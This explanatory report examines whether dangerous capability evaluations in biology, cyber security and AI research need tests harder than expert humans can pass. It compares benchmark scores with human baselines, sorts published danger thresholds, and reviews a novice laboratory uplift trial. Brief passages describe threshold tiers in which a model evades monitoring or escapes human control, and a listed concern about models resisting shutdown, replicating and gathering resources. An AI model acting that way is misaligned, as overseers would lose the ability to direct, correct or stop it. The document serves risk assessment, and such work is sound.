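# Do dangerous capability evaluations need tests above expert human level?

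## What does it mean to test an AI system above expert human level?

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own. They mainly cover biology, chemistry, cyber security and automated AI research. AI developers, government institutes and independent groups run them, usually around the release of a new model. Developers publish the results in system cards or model reports, and use them when deciding which safeguards a model needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, describes them as a key component of companies' safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

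Many dangerous capability evaluations compare a model's score with those of human specialists. In early 2023 models mostly scored below the specialists, but in late 2026 they score above them on most published biology tests. Evaluators now have to decide whether the next tests should be ones that even the best specialists fail. That choice depends on what a test is for and on which specialists people mean when they call a model "expert".

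### From a threat model to a test

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they lack, and what the AI system would supply. Designers work out which skill the system would need to supply it, then write safer tasks that test this skill. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 wants to make a known pathogen. The assumed barrier is specialised laboratory technique, so the worrying skill is giving PhD-level advice on technique that a beginner can follow, and the matching test is a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Each of these steps is an assumption. If the group's real obstacle were money or materials, a perfect score on troubleshooting would be weak evidence of danger.

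In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno says an evaluation should identify, among other things, the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources the actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Comparing a model's score with an expert's gives evidence about the bottleneck and required expertise, but not about the other items.

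No single test covers a whole path to harm, so evaluators arrange tasks from easy to hard. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) describes such a sequence for biology. It starts with exam questions, on which models already scored with the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants. Next are questions whose answers can't be found through a web search. On a test of this kind run by the UK's AI Safety Institute, models matched doctoral students in biology, even though the students had an hour per question and free use of the internet. A harder test, from the AI-for-science startup FutureHouse, requires the model to find the fault in a laboratory protocol, and models fell well short of PhD researchers on it. Above that, Righetti places exercises in which beginners do real laboratory work with a model as their mentor.

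The ordering saves money because a model that fails a cheap test doesn't need an expensive one. It also gives warning, though sometimes not much. Righetti first published the essay in August 2024. By September, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

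A rule-out test measures something the threat requires, so failing it is evidence that the danger is absent. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, undergraduates score 60% on multiple-choice troubleshooting questions, and a model that scores lower could hardly guide real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further testing.

A rule-in test is at least as hard as the threat itself, so passing it is evidence that the danger is present. Righetti proposes a controlled trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet.

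Nearly all the tests with published scores are rule-out tests. A model's failure on one counts for little if evaluators did a poor job of elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. Refusals can also hide what a model can do. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, a set of three computer-based molecular biology tasks, report that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at one of the tasks, so their ability at it is unknown. The number of trials matters too. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, argue that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it cannot.

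### Which experts?

Here, expert level means the performance of a typical trained specialist in the field, and top-expert level means the performance of the few best people in the world at a task. A model is above expert level when it does better than any individual human expert. Published results seldom distinguish these levels. McCaslin and colleagues point to model reports that claim scores "above human average" without defining which humans, and Liu and colleagues say there is "no consensus on who exactly constitutes an 'expert.'"

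Expert human level usually means an average expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory questions, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) cites this score as a sign of the test's difficulty. On a sister test for molecular biology, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a model from Meta, defines the human expert as the median biologist answering questions relevant to their expertise, who scores 33%.

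Other comparisons use a higher threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a task from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. Participants get a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of further sequences, and design new ones that should score well. Dyno has given the task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one threshold at the 75th percentile of these people and another at the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design. On prediction it also passed the 90th percentile, and one of its eight runs beat the best participant.

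Mythos 5.1 outperforms nine in ten strong specialists at a bounded prediction problem, but the same document shows it falling short of a knowledgeable specialist as a partner in open-ended planning. Anthropic asked specialists to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4, where 3 means it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 means it offered the rare insights of a world-leading one. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet rated any Anthropic model at the level of a world-leading specialist, the level that matters for the company's threshold on novel weapons.

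Another possible comparison is with a team that has ample time. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to the work of large, top-tier teams, but the human baselines behind most test scores are very different. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same test under stated conditions, which are often tight. Dyno's participants had two to three hours. The biologists who took ABC-Bench held PhDs or had equivalent industry experience. They had at most five hours for each task, were paid $200 for finishing it, and averaged between 20% and 33%.

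Liu and colleagues suspect that their own study design held these experts back. The tasks required code, whereas a biologist would more naturally use dedicated design software, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. The groups were also small. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored at the 58th percentile of experts on one task, the 69th on another and the 100th on a third, but the 100th percentile meant outscoring only nine people. A specialist with familiar tools, colleagues and a few months would be much harder to outscore than the same specialist in the baseline.

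### The Virology Capabilities Test in September 2026

These meanings can differ widely even on one set of questions, as the Virology Capabilities Test shows. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built the test with 322 questions, many with images, about practical work in a virology laboratory. Most take the form "this experiment went wrong, which of these factors matter?" The test leaves out overtly hazardous material. An answer earns credit only if it picks out all the correct options, which helps to explain why specialists score so badly in their own field.

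Anthropic considers a score on this test notable if it meets the expert average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times that average. The model still missed 42% of the available credit, so the test is not saturated, meaning scores are not too high for evaluators to tell models apart.

It is less clear how well the test still separates the newest models. On the current version, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the older version the order was reversed, with Mythos 5 at 0.56 and Opus 5 at 0.59. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. The two models may be equally good at virology, or the questions they still get wrong may be hard for reasons that have little to do with virology, such as ambiguous wording. We cannot tell which from the scores alone.

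An average also doesn't show how well the best human performs. SecureBio has compared models with both the median and the best specialist. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) said that GPT-4o had matched the median virologist. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every specialist who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all. In about two years, models went from matching the median specialist to scoring higher than all of them, with nearly half the marks still to gain.

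In the two long-form virology tasks in Anthropic's card, the model works through a long chain of design steps instead of answering separate questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic gives no human score alongside that threshold, so the results show that the model passed a threshold Anthropic chose but don't show how it compares with experts of any kind.

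A model can outscore every participant on a quiz without doing anything that no expert can do. Specialists wrote the answers to the virology questions, so at least one expert could answer each question, and a model can get the highest total by knowing about more topics than any one specialist. The same is true of World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, higher than every specialist except one, who answered only two questions. But graders mark the answers against a list of what a good answer must and must not contain, and a person has to know enough to write that list.

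To test a model above expert level, evaluators need tasks that the best people do not complete, and a way to grade them that does not require an expert to know the answer already. Dyno's RNA task comes close. Graders compare predictions and designs with laboratory measurements, so a sequence that outperforms anything a human proposed gets a higher score even if no one can explain why it works.

### Saturation since 2023

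Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025, compared model scores on eleven biology and chemistry benchmarks with human baselines. In early 2023 the models mostly scored below experts. Two years later they clearly outscored experts on most of the benchmarks and were close to a perfect score. The Virology Capabilities Test was the main exception. Benchmarks of this kind then made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, so a good part of the evidence in system cards was becoming less informative at the same time.

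According to Ho and Berg, a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is "highly ambiguous" because question sets leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. Once a test saturates, every new model gets a high score and therefore an ambiguous result.

In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard covering more than three years of models from nine companies, and reported that frontier models had passed the human-expert baselines and were still improving. Models already have perfect scores on some newer tests, such as two of the three tasks in ABC-Bench. The newer tests on which models can still improve tend to be ones on which human experts do very badly. On World Class Bio, for example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a mean of 14% for people with PhDs and 47.9% for the best model in its comparison.

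| Test | Human reference | High model score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, average of virologists in their own sub-areas | 58%, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| Long-form virology, two tasks | None given; Anthropic's mark is 80% | 81% and 87%, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33%, median of biologists on matched questions | 56.2%, GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) |
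| World Class Bio | 14%, mean of people with PhDs | 53.2%, GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) |
| ABC-Bench, laboratory robot scripting | 20%, mean of nine biologists | 100%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Liu and colleagues) |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | 33%, mean of twelve biologists | 100%, Claude Opus 4.6, on the samples it did not refuse (Liu and colleagues) |
| ABC-Bench, task with no published method | 22%, mean of thirteen biologists | 78%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Liu and colleagues) |

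Evaluators draw different lessons from scores like these. Some want harder tests because the old ones no longer distinguish between models. Ho and Berg think that meaningfully reducing the uncertainty may require harder evaluations, and Cai said in December 2025 that a next generation of tests beyond human expert performance would need a new set of tools. Others think that ranking stronger and stronger models is a separate task from judging a threat, and that many threats never required more than expert ability. The small group in the example from McCaslin and colleagues lacks PhD-level advice. If a model can already supply it, a test that PhDs fail adds nothing about that group, and evaluators would learn more by checking whether beginners can use the advice. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe their team's work as moving in roughly this direction, from testing whether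 a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Part of the disagreement is over what "harder" means. Righetti also asks for harder tests, and a trial of novices in a laboratory would be much harder for a model to pass than any quiz, but nobody in that trial has to outperform an expert.

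## Which published danger thresholds ask for more than expert ability?

Some developers publish capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. If no threshold required more than an expert can already do, evaluators would have little reason to write tests that experts fail, and could spend the money on trials with beginners. Most of the thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic have published concern expert competence, supplied to more people or at greater speed. A few concern what only the best people in the world can do. Only two clauses, both OpenAI's, plainly describe ability that no human has.

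Published danger thresholds fall into four kinds. Wider-access thresholds concern giving expert competence to people who lack it. Greater-scale thresholds concern the same competence in larger quantity, or faster, more reliable or cheaper than before. Thresholds of parity with the best concern work that only the few leading people in a field can do, and beyond-human thresholds concern work that even they cannot do. A threshold about speed alone belongs with greater scale, even when no person could match the speed. If a model does a week of routine analysis in a minute, an expert could still pass every test of the analysis itself.

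Many clauses fit more than one kind. The least demanding reading is then the one that matters to an evaluator, because a model that satisfies it has arguably already crossed the threshold.

### What OpenAI counts as new

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical capability could open a new kind of route to such harm, with "no ready precedent."

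These thresholds date from version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. It kept the two-level scale in the meantime. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated a new security model Critical on 5 November, after rating its predecessor High.

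OpenAI's account of what makes a danger new is looser than the phrase "no ready precedent", which sounds like a demand for something no human has done. OpenAI tracks an area only if the danger meets five criteria, which it says Meta's framework partly informed: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about as described ("at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost") with tools like those of 2021 and no frontier AI. Something people have already done can therefore count as net new if frontier AI makes it possible at a new scale, for a new threat actor, or at a lower cost.

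Under the net-new criterion, a danger can count as new even if it requires no more than expert ability. If a specialist could make a known pathogen in 2021 but an undergraduate could not, and a model now lets the undergraduate do it, the outcome is net new because the actor has changed. If a criminal group that could manage ten break-ins a month can now manage a thousand, the outcome is net new because of the scale, even if the group's own staff could have carried out each break-in. An attack that used to cost a million dollars and now costs a thousand is also net new because of the lower cost.

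Uplift usually means how much better a person does with an AI system than with other available tools, and those tools keep improving. OpenAI fixed its comparison at 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so a model can provide a great deal of help by this measure even if it is no better than last year's model. A trial that compares a new model with the internet of 2026, where search engines answer with AI, would understate the help that OpenAI's wording describes.

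### OpenAI's High thresholds

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help they would not otherwise have had, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Because the threats are already known, somebody already has the competence to make them. The threshold is purely about wider access. OpenAI associates it with more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups, but does not claim that any single attack becomes worse.

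OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, supports this reading. It divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into three tiers and uses the High wording for Tier 2. As an example of Tier 2 help, it describes accurate, detailed information similar to what a person would get by talking directly to subject experts, and hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals. Help that "lowers barriers to experts" is in Tier 1. OpenAI doesn't explain why it put help for experts in the lower tier, though a specialist working on a known threat has less to gain.

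In cyber security, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The concern is a larger volume of the attacks that already happen. Skilled attackers can do this work now, but their numbers and working hours are limited. Tier 2 of the governance framework also covers reliability, by mentioning consistency, and access, by mentioning small organisations as the beneficiaries.

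The same tier requires "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. So OpenAI expects novelty below the top level in cybersecurity, whereas in biology novelty helps define the top level. This difference makes sense because novelty is more common in cybersecurity. Security researchers routinely find previously unknown flaws, and a flaw that resembles those in other programs is new only in a modest sense. A new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones would be much rarer. The word "novel" alone is therefore little guide to how much ability a threshold requires.

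OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement means that the model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. A mid-career engineer is a typical trained specialist, but no company could have hired one for every member of staff in 2024. The threshold is about scale, and an evaluator could check the skill part against ordinary engineers.

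### OpenAI's Critical thresholds

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. The consequences at Critical are stricter: for each Critical threshold, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The ability required only partly rises with the consequences, because each of the three Critical thresholds consists of two alternatives joined by "or", and the two often differ in kind.

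A model meets OpenAI's biological threshold if it "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector." OpenAI's example of this severity is a new agent comparable to those in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which OpenAI describes as combining high mortality with easy transmission. Because the user is already an expert, the model has to supply something that this particular expert lacks.

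The expert could lack labour, in which case the model does in weeks what the expert could have done alone in years. The expert could also lack knowledge from a neighbouring field, which other specialists have, or an idea that nobody has had. Only the last case requires ability beyond any human. The word "novel" doesn't restrict the clause to that case, since every known chemical weapon was novel when it was first made, and chemists made them without help from AI. The wording also doesn't specify whether the model must match the best human inventors of such threats or only save an able one a lot of time. Matching the best is probably the natural reading, because OpenAI reserves the clause for harms without ready precedent, but a strict reader could accept less.

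A model can also meet the same threshold if, connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention. Regulated threats are already known, so a model could meet this criterion without doing anything that experts can't. It would need expert competence at every step and unusual reliability across all of them, but only the lack of human involvement would be unprecedented. A test could use a harmless substitute task that competent laboratory workers regularly complete.

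OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber security also has two clauses. One covers a model with tools that finds and develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The other clause covers a model that devises and carries out new strategies against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

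Top security researchers find zero-day flaws in well-defended systems, but only in one system or a few at a time. No individual finds flaws of every severity across many such systems. So each item in the zero-day clause requires roughly the skill of the best people, and the whole clause requires more output than any one of them could produce. The clause on new strategies also requires top human skill. OpenAI writes that novel operations "generally pose the most serious threat, as they are unpredictable and scarce". If they are scarce, they already exist, in the work of a few capable groups.

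The wording has also loosened a little in use. OpenAI repeated the threshold almost word for word in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra*, which placed the Astra model at Critical, described the level as finding unknown flaws and developing ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This description omits "all severity levels" and makes human involvement a matter of degree. A person could choose targets and review results without guiding each step, which would arguably count as intervention under the original wording. The description may only be a summary for general readers, but an evaluator working from it would build a different test than one working from the original threshold.

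The *Preparedness Framework* mentions ability beyond humans in only one clause, in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines this level as fully automated AI research and says either of two signs is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

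The lagging indicator measures the speed of progress. OpenAI's example is a generation of model improvement in four weeks, which would have taken about twenty weeks in 2024. Many agents, each no better than a good human researcher, might achieve that speed by working in parallel around the clock. They might not, if progress depends on a few insights or on computing power that the agents have to share. Still, a company could cross this threshold without having a system that outperforms the best human at research.

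Relying on the lagging indicator is awkward, though, because at one generation every four weeks, "several months" means that about three generations of models would appear before the indicator was satisfied. The leading indicator is meant to give earlier warning, and it is the one that would require a test above expert level, if "superhuman" has its usual meaning. OpenAI doesn't say in the threshold what the agent must be superhuman at. An agent could run a superhuman number of experiments but be mediocre at choosing which to run.

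### Access and severity

The two levels reflect an older distinction in discussions of AI and weapons, between widening access to known harms and raising the worst harm that anyone could cause. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, recorded in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, has a threshold that concerns only access. It covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stated concern was that such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage", with no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

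Wider access to a weapon and greater severity both raise expected harm, but only greater severity makes the worst attack worse. Suppose a thousand people could make some weapon and one in a hundred thousand of them would try in a given year. Raising the number of capable people to a million raises the expected number of attempts from one a century to ten a year, but the worst attack is no worse than before. If the number of people stays at a thousand but the weapon becomes a hundred times as deadly, expected harm rises a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, and the worst attack becomes a hundred times as deadly. Someone who worries mainly about recoverable disasters will care more about the increase in numbers, while someone who worries about civilisation failing to recover will care more about the worst case.

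Access and severity correspond only roughly to expert and above-expert ability. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns access, and the clause on novel threats, which mentions millions of deaths, concerns severity. But an automated laboratory that made a known agent would widen access and still count as Critical. A malicious expert might also cause unprecedented harm by combining known methods that nobody had been reckless enough to combine. Severity is a property of the outcome, so a skill test can indicate it only if we assume which missing skill prevents the harm.

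### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, splits its weapons thresholds along the same line as OpenAI. CB-1 covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, which is a matter of access, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The word "novel" is as hard to interpret here as in OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic's expert ratings suggest what it means in practice. The rating that matters for CB-2 is that of a world-leading specialist, so on that scale a model could cross the threshold by matching the best human experts without exceeding them.

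Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed substantially. The earlier policy in ETO AGORA's archive covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or that could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. An entry-level researcher is below expert level. The newer threshold refers to large, top-tier teams and to the pace of the whole field.

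The newer wording also shows how hard it is to define such a threshold precisely. Version 3 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean a doubling in either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Doubling the rate of capability progress is the more demanding condition, because researchers who get twice as much done may still produce much less than twice the progress if experiments take as long to run as before. Version 3.1 included a clearer definition, and Anthropic said the change didn't significantly alter the substance.

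Under both readings the threshold is a rate of progress, which can't be compared with a human expert's ability. Large numbers of competent agents could cross this threshold, as they could OpenAI's lagging indicator. Anthropic's wording implies twice the pace of 2018 to 2024, while OpenAI's implies five times the pace of 2024. A model might cross one threshold and stay well short of the other, so one company's announcement that its model has or hasn't reached "the" threshold for automated research may not apply to the other's.

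Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025, it said it had sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies", and that its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025). Severity concerns outcomes, so this principle doesn't determine whether a model has to outperform anyone. In April 2026, the company introduced another type of level, the tracked capability level, in certain domains.

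### The clauses sorted

Where a threshold has alternatives, each has its own row in the table, because a model needs to satisfy only one of them.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help novices create known threats | Wider access |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical: novel threat | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | Parity with the best; on a loose reading, greater scale |
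| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical: automation | Complete the full cycle for a regulated or novel threat with no human | Greater scale, if the threat is a regulated one |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Greater scale |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical: exploits | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems with no human | Parity with the best, at greater scale |
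| OpenAI, cyber, Critical: strategies | Devise and execute new attack strategies from a high-level goal | Parity with the best |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Equal a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Greater scale |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical: leading indicator | Be a superhuman research scientist | Beyond any human |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical: lagging indicator | Deliver a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Greater scale |
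| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 3 | Surpass the most expert humans on most complex projects, and evade monitoring | Beyond any human |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Wider access |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Parity with the best |
| Anthropic, automated research | Compress two years of AI progress into one | Greater scale |

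The row on loss of control comes from the governance framework, where the term means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At Tier 2, the model's impact is broadly that of an expert human on complex, sustained tasks, and it can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, the model outperforms "the most expert humans" on most complex projects, works on its own for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI gives the example of a system that exceeds the world's leading experts across varied, open-ended projects.

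This is the plainest statement of above-expert ability in any of these thresholds, but outside the risks related to self-improvement, OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially. The tier also requires stealth, and a model may have stealth or skill without the other. A model with expert skill that can reliably evade monitoring belongs in Tier 2, though it might well be more dangerous than an above-expert model whose reasoning people could read.

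For some abilities, a comparison with people makes no sense. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories, which are areas of concern that don't yet meet its five criteria. One of them is a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and gather resources for its own operation. Human experts can't copy themselves onto another server, so there's no human score for a model to exceed. Evaluators can test directly whether the model can do these things.

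### Crossing a threshold by failing to rule it out

A threshold describes what a model can do, but a company can act before it has shown that the model can do it. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It took this approach with Astra on 7 August, when it said only that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI also treats the results of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

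A threshold can therefore take effect at a lower level of ability than its text describes. Suppose a threshold requires a model to match the best experts, but the hardest test available is a rule-out test that a typical specialist passes. Once a model passes that test, a cautious company has to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that passing such a test doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI validates its test results through consultations with experts, expensive evaluations by outside groups, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

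This makes the exact wording of a threshold, such as "superhuman research-scientist agent", less important at a company that keeps to the precaution and will act once it has a very good agent whose limits it can't find. The wording still matters a great deal if the company later wants to argue that a model that does extremely well on every expert-level test is below the threshold, because that argument needs evidence about the gap between expert and superhuman ability.

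### Limits stated without a human yardstick

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that the whole industry agree on limits to how far AI should surpass human ability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and human capabilities advanced, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. No company has to follow the proposal.

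If companies adopted it, all of these limits would fall in a range that the thresholds in the table barely cover. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI described it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Computing it doesn't require experts to set or grade questions, so developers could still use it on models that outperform experts.

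But perplexity measures general strength. Two models with the same perplexity could differ in whether they would help with a weapon, or in how well they conduct a long attack on a network. The proposal seems to take more than general strength into account, since under it the first limit should give priority to monitorability, meaning how well people can still follow what a model is doing.

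## Does helping a novice make a known weapon take more than expert competence?

OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern known weapons in the hands of people with only basic training. The argument that these thresholds need no test above expert level is that human specialists made every known biological and chemical weapon, so specialist competence is enough. A novice lacks that competence, and perhaps money, materials and equipment as well. If an AI system has the competence, it is still uncertain whether the novice can get it from the system in a usable form. Evaluators should therefore watch novices work with the system, and would learn little from asking it questions that specialists fail.

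Many weapons were developed by teams, so one person relying on a model would need it to cover more fields than any single expert does. But an expert in each field could still pass that field's test, so one expert-level test per field would be enough.

The uncertain step is whether a model can pass its competence on to a novice. Laboratory studies, written tests and planning exercises have given mixed results.

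### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The novice trial that Righetti called for in 2024 took place a year later in a reduced form, with Righetti as one of the senior authors. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran with 153 participants between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with all known AI tools blocked.

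Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff told them what to achieve, but they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was finishing all three tasks in the core sequence (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

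Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence. The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial turned out to be too small to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

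Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, because so few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Other results also suggest that AI helped. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site interprets the data as ruling out a large effect with some confidence while leaving the exact size open.

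The trial is fairly good evidence that the models gave modest help in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about why the help was modest. If people failed because they lacked manual skill, extra knowledge would not have helped them, even knowledge beyond expert level. If they failed because of bad advice, the models lacked expert competence at the steps that mattered, and a test at expert level could have revealed this.

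### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and the American think tank RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), concentrates on the DNA assembly task because part of it is planning that can be done at a desk. Before starting in the lab, novices have to work out which pieces of DNA to use and which method will join them, and a model ought to be useful for this.

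The original analysis had made this step look easy, counting 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 ended up with the correct product, which suggested that most failures happened in the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what people used in their last attempt, and found that 27 of the 60 had the wrong materials and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29).

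The 41% is an upper bound, because people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway, and those who chose well may have been more careful workers overall. Still, 31 of the 60 had gone wrong before their skill with the equipment could matter. Their models had either given them bad advice, as the transcripts often show, or failed to get good advice across. A competent molecular biologist with time to look at the sequences could have avoided the mistake, so at this step the trial was in effect testing people whose adviser was not yet an expert.

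Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, and it fits the perfect scores that recent models get on the DNA design task in ABC-Bench. But it is a prediction about people based on the behaviour of models, and such predictions have a poor record. Before seeing the Active Site results, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, about five times the real figure. They also overestimated the other group, expecting 12% to finish.

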